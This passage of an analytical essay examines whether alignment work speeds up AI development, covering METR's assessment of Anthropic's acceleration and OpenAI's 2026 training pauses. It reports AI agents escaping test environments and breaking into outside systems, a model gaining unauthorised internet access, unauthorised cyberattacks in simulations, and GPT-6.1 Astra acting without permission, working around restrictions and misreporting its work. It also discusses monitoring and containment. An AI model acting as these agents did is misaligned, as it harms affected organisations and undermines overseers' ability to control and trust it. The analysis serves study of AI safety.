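Todd's revenue figures strengthen the charge. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an 8-fold annual rate in 2026. He thinks growth sped up because Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, made up a rising share of the total. More revenue pays for more computing power. But Claude's customers might have bought a rival's model if Claude had not existed, so the figures don't show how much Anthropic added to the industry's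 revenue.

Anthropic's defenders reply that it spread safety practices through the industry. OpenAI published a similar safety policy three months after Anthropic's first version, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. METR, which had helped develop the idea of such policies, was also urging companies to adopt them.

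The spread of a written policy is also weaker evidence than a change in what companies do. Anthropic was the best-known advocate of a firm promise to pause but gave it up under competitive pressure, and other companies could follow its example in this too.

The founders might also have sped up AI just as much by staying at OpenAI. The growth equation shows why counting companies doesn't settle this. Suppose one laboratory splits into two equal halves that keep all their results secret. With λ at 0.6, each half moves at only 66% of the original speed, because it has half the researchers. If the second laboratory instead hires entirely new people, matches the first in size, and the two share all their results, both move about 1.5 times as fast as the original. A new company could therefore slow progress by a third or speed it up by half, depending on whether it brings in new people and money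 and how freely the companies share ideas.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Rivals' internal records would be the most direct evidence that Anthropic has sped up their work. The charge would be much stronger if planning documents showed that OpenAI or Google moved a release forward or enlarged a training run because of Anthropic. Public release dates are weaker evidence. Companies often release models within days of one another, but they may have planned the dates months earlier.

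Funding records could show whether the alternative for Anthropic's investors was another AI company or something unrelated to AI. Employment records could show the same for its staff. If most of its capability researchers came from OpenAI and Google and would have stayed there, Anthropic added little labour to the field.

Researchers could test this reply by identifying safeguards that take money or time and checking when each company adopted them. The reply would be stronger if several rivals adopted a safeguard soon after Anthropic did, with no law or government request to explain it, or if a rival delayed a model because of a policy it had copied from Anthropic. It would be weaker if rivals loosened their policies soon after February 2026 and cited Anthropic's decision.

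Comparing Anthropic's speed with OpenAI's and Google's would also help. If those two companies sped up by as much as Anthropic at about the same time, for reasons of their own, the field might have sped up even without Anthropic. So far, Anthropic is the only one of the three whose speed an outside evaluator has measured in detail.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR published that assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

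The evaluators held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. Anthropic also gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys, and figures on how much code people wrote and on spending on running AI agents. The company refused a small number of requests. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models.

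METR had reason to expect little change in pace. Ideas get harder to find, and much of the past progress came from larger training runs, so a company would need much more of some other input to speed up noticeably. After seeing the evidence, most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some members disagreed.

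### The benchmark estimate

The main public evidence on Anthropic's pace of development is its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models affected the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. METR dated such models by when most employees could use them. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that including the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. They also made a lasting change in speed look more likely than a single jump. Someone who watched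 only public releases could have seen one unusually good model and no change in the trend.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

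When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company recovering from a slow period would speed up even without help from AI.

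The index also favours tasks whose answers a computer or another model can check. Agents have so far been much better at raising scores than at designing research, so a doubling on well-specified tasks could come with a much smaller gain in research judgement. METR said its estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

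Even a true doubling would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun. METR compared two periods, and a change from one steady rate to a faster one could produce the same result. In an explosion, the rate would have to keep rising by itself. Ord's point about chess ratings also applies to the index, because a constant number of points a year can represent exponential growth on another scale.

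### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was still an important source of progress, but it did not start growing faster when the scores did. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic just used its new money to enlarge its training runs faster than before.

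Hiring may also have contributed to the acceleration, and one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, which it guessed was about 80%. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence behind METR's estimate.

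The interviews suggest how AI could speed up development. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that programming a single idea could once take up to two days, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, staff now try far more ideas. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant, but they saw early signs that it would soon do more of the work without people.

The weakest evidence comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, where staff voted with emoji. In October, users of the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR was right to treat the polls as very loose evidence, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought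 AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months in ideas, data, or computing power for training and experiments. If METR is right, this would remove one of the main doubts about a software-driven explosion. Chan and colleagues could not settle that doubt because they lacked data on experiments. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and was not confident in its final view. Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version, so outsiders cannot test it against the arguments of sceptics such as Naam.

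### Code output and research speed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines a day as before 2025. Anthropic added that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

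Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July what eight times as much code might mean for research. He stressed that the conclusions were his own and that some colleagues disagreed. His simplest model is

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code output, β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in a researcher's total useful output. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is about 2.8. The model assumes that AI gives no help at all with anything except code.

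Kwa found that, over the range he considered plausible, the answer hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other tasks, so AI must be speeding up coding enormously to produce eight times as much code. A smaller speed-up explains the same output if code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend nearly all their time coding. The differences in coding speed-up and in time spent coding almost cancel out.

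Kwa thought the quality of the code mattered more. If AI helps most with unimportant code, U falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines for the same job, U falls to about 2. People may also use AI to write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand, sometimes for fun. Allowing for all this, he settled on a U of about 2.5.

Research also needs computing power, so if researchers get 2.5 times as much done, the company speeds up by less than that. Kwa used an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which overall speed rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55. By that estimate, 2.5 times the output makes the company about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take about 3.5 times the output. If the 12-fold figure from the Slack polls were true of research, Anthropic would be moving almost four times as fast, which is above the range METR considered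 unsurprising.

The figures look less contradictory side by side, because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it refers to | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Staff's own estimate of their productivity, October 2026 | Slack polls seen by METR |
| 8 | Lines of code per engineer, spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| 2.5 | A researcher's useful output, from help with code alone | Kwa |
| 1.9 | Growth of benchmark scores, from all causes | METR |
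| About 1.7 | Overall speed due to AI | Calculated from Kwa's 2.5, or from METR's 1.9 and 80% |

In the last row, multiplying the extra 0.9 by METR's 80% guess gives 0.72, for a total speed of 1.72. Kwa's estimate leads to nearly the same number from different data. This is mildly reassuring about both, though each depends on a rough guess and the agreement may be luck.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

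The exact number matters because Anthropic treats a sustained doubling of its pace, caused by AI, as a warning sign. In April 2026 it said that AI's effect was "well short of" that. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, still reported no sustained doubling due to AI. According to thezvi, the card put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

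METR's estimate doesn't directly contradict this. The benchmark trend of 1.9 includes the effects of hiring and all other factors, while Anthropic's threshold counts only AI's contribution. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the company's total pace of development would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI alone had doubled it. But 2.25 is well within METR's interval, so Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it has, based on her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy.

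Anthropic was also less certain in private than in public. It wrote in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It said that, overall, the public report understated the acceleration.

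METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This was the second time METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the danger but not its account of the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. It found that Anthropic had relied on too small a staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated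 all of it.

These reviews partly support the reply to Anthropic's critics, because the company publishes risk reports under its new policy and lets an outsider criticise them in public. But the reviews also show why such reports are a weak replacement for a promise to pause. Anthropic writes the first assessment itself, and METR's correction of the August report came about three months later, when the company already had stronger models.

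### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. It said readers must therefore rely on its judgement far more than they should on such an important question.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

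The same concern led Soares to recommend secrecy for powerful interpretability results, and secrecy may well be right here too, because ideas that stay inside one company speed up the field less. But Anthropic profits from keeping these secrets, so its judgement about which ones are dangerous deserves some suspicion. Even if the details stay secret, rivals now know that a competitor has probably doubled its speed, and that may be enough to make them spend more on automating their own research.

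Showing the full report to a government would avoid some of this conflict, since officials could check the evidence without passing it to competitors. thezvi wants the US Congress to ask for the report, and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it use a subpoena if necessary. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy and what new safety measures it will take. The analysis would help readers only if it included some of the evidence METR had to leave out.

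Benjamin Todd projected from Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads that Claude would lead most of the company's research by the middle of 2027 and be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The figures cover only a few months and are based on ratings made by Claude models. An assistant can also take over the easier quarter of a job much faster than the rest. METR's finding makes an early date more plausible, but it isn't good evidence for any particular date.

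### AI's contribution and alignment's contribution

METR measured how much AI contributes to AI research, not how much alignment contributes, so its guess of 80% can't show that safety work caused even a large part of Anthropic's acceleration.

Alignment presumably helped make Claude a better assistant by raising the share of its work that researchers can use, but so did larger training runs, better data and better software for running agents. A company that cared nothing about catastrophe would still have trained its models to follow instructions, because its researchers would have demanded it.

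Anthropic could separate the two with an experiment. Chen and colleagues have used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 without most of the usual alignment training. The company could give that version and the finished one the same set of old research tasks, in a closed environment where neither could do damage. Reviewers who didn't know which model had done the work would decide how much of it they could use. They would also record why they rejected the rest, because dishonest results and honest failures need different remedies.

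Suppose reviewers could use 60% of the early version's work and 80% of the finished version's. Usable output would be a third higher, and with λ at 0.6, research would go 19% faster. That is an upper limit, because people still do part of the research and some of the gain might come from skills the training taught by accident. A result near zero would suggest that this part of Anthropic's alignment work contributes little to the company's acceleration.

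The company's ordinary records could supply the rest. Staff could note how long they spend checking Claude's work, how much of it they throw away, and which tasks they keep for themselves because they don't trust it. If checking time fell after an improvement in alignment but stayed the same after an improvement in ability alone, trust would be a separate cause of the speed-up. METR already had access to surveys, agent spending and code output, so a later assessment could collect these figures too. Anthropic could also publish most of them without revealing how it trains its models.

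## Training pauses and a shelved release in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training and gave up one planned release, each time at least partly because models had gone beyond their instructions. Anthropic also paused some training. If poor alignment delays developers, better alignment would speed up AI development, and the length of these delays offers another way to make a rough estimate of how much.

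### What the companies stopped

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from doing research in which they could run code or reach the internet, then allowed it again case by case. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

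On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the July incident, might be able to attack well-defended computer systems without human help. It slowed Astra's development and release while it tightened security. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

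Anthropic, by contrast, insisted in mid-August that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Its models had also broken into real systems during tests.

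On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that the company meant to keep offline gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and now trains those models without the live internet.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of how the model behaved in internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It wasn't the model behind the incident of 20 September, and the training pause didn't affect it, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI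 откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). OpenAI never released the model, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

### Finding faults and repairing them

Safety work both caused much of this delay and ended it. Tests and monitoring cause delay by revealing faults that a less careful developer would miss. Alignment methods end the delay by fixing those faults, or avoid it by preventing them.

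GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have come out in October if OpenAI had not tested whether it stayed within its permissions, or if its training had taught it to stay within them. The model would have been safer in the second case. More safety work can therefore delay a release or bring it forward, depending on the kind of work.

A test can also shorten a delay, because a company that has stopped for safety needs some evidence to justify starting again. OpenAI supported the release of GPT-6 Astra partly with a new test that imitated the July incident. The test gives a model very hard tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 48% for Sol and zero for Astra on what looks like a version of the same test.

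The UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite result. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have noticed that it was in a simulation. Still, Astra looks better aligned than its predecessor on one test and worse on another. A company ends a pause when the evidence satisfies it, so a test that wrongly reassured the company would end the pause just as real alignment would.

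OpenAI ended the September pause mostly through containment rather than alignment. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a possible route to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and cut off the live internet. It gave "the current state of alignment research" as one reason for training offline, so it was using containment in place of alignment it didn't have. So far, working offline seems to be a small burden. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most testing, and has built an offline collection of web material for agents to practise on, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

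It is less clear what ended the delay that GPT-6.1 Astra's faults caused. OpenAI planned to investigate the causes of the faults and to build new models by training the same base further. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, which is consistent with having fixed the faults. But InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI also extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for the new model, so it may have limited the effects of some faults without removing them.

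Such faults could become harder to avoid as models improve. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less likely to give up when a task got difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had described a similar problem in July. When its earlier models met a restriction, they stopped and went back to the user, but a newer one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it.

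A model needs persistence to do long research tasks. If persistence also makes more of its work unusable, the usable share of AI research falls as models become more capable. In the growth equation, this is the case where alignment can decide whether progress accelerates. But a few models from one company are weak evidence for this trend, and if OpenAI did fix the problem in seven weeks, the trade-off isn't very severe yet.

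### The size of the brake

One way to judge the delays is to compare them with the normal pace of progress. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a week is worth a little over a quarter of a point:

| Delay at OpenAI | Length | Progress on the index in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, summer | 14 days | 0.5 points |
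| Largest planned run, if it was due to start in late July | About 35 days | 1.3 points |
| Training of the most capable models, September | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| From GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release to GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 to 47 days | 0.7 to 1.8 points |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some of the time twice. The training pauses could have delayed progress by at most about 46 days, or just under two points, and by that much only if the largest run was ready in late July and all later progress had to wait for it. If the chips or the data weren't ready, holding the run back caused a shorter delay, or perhaps none. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 had about 13 months earlier, a slightly faster gain than Epoch's trend, even though OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training.

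Counting the days paused probably overstates the loss. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued through the summer, and OpenAI could use idle chips elsewhere. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety. Some of that work, such as safer environments and better automatic monitoring, will make later runs less likely to stop. But OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many of those delays would be too small to appear in a list of pauses.

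The shelved release doesn't seem to have set OpenAI back either. According to company figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also had other models to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before. That launch came during the September pause, which stopped the training of new models but not the sale of finished ones.

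The permanent safeguards may matter more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring increases the computing power needed for monitored work by about 20%. If OpenAI monitored all its research, the same computing power would do only 83% as much work. If we treat computing power like research labour, with λ at 0.6, research would go about 10% slower, losing more than five weeks every year. The real figure must be lower, because OpenAI monitors mainly the runs and uses that involve tools. If it monitored half its research computing, it would lose about three weeks a year, close to the 25 days of the two pauses.

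Better alignment would remove only part of this overhead. The detectors that use the least compute check every token a model produces, however well it behaves, and pass anything suspicious to systems that use more compute. A well-aligned model would trigger those systems less often. To remove the rest of the overhead, OpenAI would have to trust the model enough to stop checking it.

The slowdown at one company in 2026 lasted weeks, perhaps as much as two months. People have claimed effects of about the same size for ChatGPT's release, though ChatGPT affected the whole field. A pause at one company slows the field only if its rivals don't use the time to catch up. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before during the same months, so any effect of Anthropic's pause was small compared with whatever was speeding up its progress.

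A similar delay could set a company back further in the future. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. When models do more of the research, a company that can't use its best model for a month will lose more progress than it would today.

### Other explanations for the delays

Better security would have prevented some of these delays even if the models had behaved no better. The July agents got out through a software flaw, and the September model exploited a configuration error. Agents that respected their limits would have left both alone. Either improvement would have been enough, so the time that might have been saved can't be attributed to alignment alone.

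OpenAI also held Astra back in August because of the risk of misuse. It had to keep criminals from using Astra for attacks, as well as keep Astra from attacking anyone on its own. A model that did exactly what each user asked would have failed the first requirement. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse, and in tests designed to get past its refusals, it turned down 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That training is a form of alignment with the developer's wishes, but OpenAI also restricted who could use the most advanced abilities.

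Legal risk must have mattered too. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of those organisations might sue, so OpenAI had reason to stop such activity whatever it thought about the long-term dangers of AI. The company was also under public pressure. Researchers, including some of its own, had signed a letter in July calling for slower development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

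Both explanations still involve poor alignment, because the organisations would have had no such complaint if the agents had stayed within their instructions. Lawsuits and bad publicity are among the ways poor alignment can slow a company down. Better alignment would prevent them, and so would speed up development just as much as if OpenAI had paused purely out of caution.

The timing of OpenAI's announcements weakly suggests that publicity played some part. The company disclosed the September pause within days but waited until 23 October to announce that it had restarted on 1 October. A company that wanted credit for its caution might do that. But OpenAI had also found flaws in software that many other companies use, and it had good reason to let the maintainers fix them before describing its tests.

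GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been a bad product, since customers don't want an assistant that acts without permission and then misreports its work. OpenAI had been selling GPT-6 Astra for less than four weeks, so skipping a version cost it relatively little. If this was the main reason OpenAI shelved the release, such delays are more dependable than if they relied on a company's conscience, because a developer that cared only about sales would delay too, though only for faults that customers notice.

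Competition may have affected when OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It came out just days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from a rival, the gap since October isn't a good measure of how long the repairs took. OpenAI does accept, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

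### Whether a company would pause without an incident

Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed an incident, and Anthropic paused during a summer when it had found incidents of its own. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had already said in July that the breach forced OpenAI to pause training.

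The July incident also led OpenAI to widen its monitoring. It had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, but after the incident it monitored all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Without the incident, OpenAI might have found fewer faults and so had fewer reasons to stop.

The August hold on Astra is better evidence that a company will slow down because of a test result. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI slowed Astra when it thought the model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.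 But OpenAI decided this within weeks of the July incident, when ignoring its own policy would have looked especially bad. The test also measured what Astra could do, so the case is weaker evidence of how a company would respond to evidence of poor alignment alone.

OpenAI says it will stop again if it has to. In an essay the company published, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes him as writing in the same essay that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. If Pachocki is right and companies act on it, alignment problems will delay AI development much more than they do now, and an alignment advance that ended the delay would speed up AI by more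 than a few weeks.

OpenAI also says that a new model, such as Astra, must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. This could slow research directly. Shelving a release mainly reduces sales, because the company can still use the model for its own research. But a model that fails this evaluation can't help build its successor until someone fixes it, so better alignment methods would shorten each round of development.

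OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests, not because of anything it had done to outsiders, so it is the closest case to a delay without an incident. But OpenAI announced the decision eight days after another of its models had reached the internet. It gave up a release rather than a training run, and kept the model's base for further training. As far as is publicly known, no company has yet stopped a major training run because of an alignment test alone.

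## Whether successful alignment lowers the total risk

In 2026, better alignment would have prevented some delays at OpenAI and some break-ins at other organisations. Michael Nielsen, who has worked on quantum computing and written a book about neural networks, thinks the harm from faster AI development may outweigh the benefit of the added safety. Even if people kept full control of superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), some people could use it to cause a catastrophe.

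### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He thought newspapers would still be giving AI little attention if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users in 2016. He also compared alignment to the controls on a nuclear bomb, which helped create the nuclear threat because nobody would build bombs that went off at random. At the time he was torn, because working on real systems might also be the only way to learn how to make them safe.

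Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, came down mostly against alignment work. His argument has four premises:

1. Customers, investors and governments want AI they can control, so companies will pay for alignment.
2. Alignment makes AI easier to sell, and the money brings superintelligence sooner.
3. The main danger of superintelligence is the power it gives to whoever directs it, whether that is a person or the machine itself.
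4. Alignment doesn't reliably limit this power, because other people can build or modify systems without the same restrictions.

He concludes that alignment work can raise the total risk even if it prevents machines from rebelling. He calls this work "market-supplied safety" and advises people to work on things the market won't pay for, such as governance, defence and slowing AI down. He doesn't deny that superintelligence will need alignment, but he thinks alignment alone won't be enough.

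RLHF is his main evidence for the first two premises, and it supports them, although estimates of the time involved range from a few days to about four months.

The first premise also weakens the conclusion. If companies will pay for alignment whatever any one researcher does, a researcher who refuses to work on it delays very little, because the company hires someone else. That is a good reason to work on something else, but a poor reason to believe Nielsen's harsher claim that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. Nielsen says he desperately hopes he is wrong about this. The claim can be true only if those researchers made the work happen sooner.

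For the fourth premise, Nielsen cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues. For a few hundred dollars, they retrained an openly available language model so that it gave far more help to someone seeking a pandemic agent. This is strong evidence about models that anyone can download. Outsiders can't retrain a model that stays on a company's servers unless the company lets them, so its restrictions last until someone steals it or builds another as good. Nielsen expects others to build equivalent models quickly, because ideas spread and computing gets cheaper. By 2023, small groups could already build better models than GPT-3. Restrictions therefore delay misuse, and their value depends on what people do in the meantime.

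Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, adds a distinction between technical alignment, which changes the AI, and external alignment, which makes the world around it safer. People prevent fires with fire codes, better materials and alarms rather than by making safe matches. This protection is expensive. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on it and still lost $55 billion to fire. The comparison slightly understates what technical alignment can do, since an AI, unlike a match, can recognise a malicious user and refuse to help. But a refusal does little good if the user can easily switch to another AI that will help.

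### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The third premise rests on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

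Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. In that world, governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad as 15%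 of people dying or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability. The last column of the table is an inference about alignment and doesn't come from him.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What alignment could change |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | An AI that refuses such requests would help |
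| Powerful states have strong reasons to cause it | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | An AI that obeys its government would not help |
| Many people each do a little damage | Much worse global warming | Refusals would miss most of it, since each act looks harmless |
| Nobody foresees the danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | An honest and capable AI might give a warning |

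Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen thinks it very likely that there are "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. He acknowledges that neither he nor a sceptical acquaintance he respects can prove their view.

Nielsen's 2026 essay makes the claim easier to defend by treating vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks bioengineering has now plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups. This version of the claim doesn't depend on a single black ball. But his conclusion now depends on how much more vulnerable the world becomes, because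 a slight increase might be acceptable if it came with a much lower chance of losing control of AI.

The vulnerable world hypothesis alone doesn't imply that faster progress is more dangerous. If people are bound to invent a technology that destroys civilization by default, and would do nothing useful with extra time, speed changes the date of the disaster but not its probability. Nielsen needs at least one of two further claims, and he makes both. The first is that superintelligence might find dangerous technologies that people never would have found, since most possible technologies will never be invented. The second is that defences often depend on institutions, which change more slowly than technology. The second claim seems safer to rely on, because it doesn't require knowing which technologies are left to discover.

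### Critch on who uses the results

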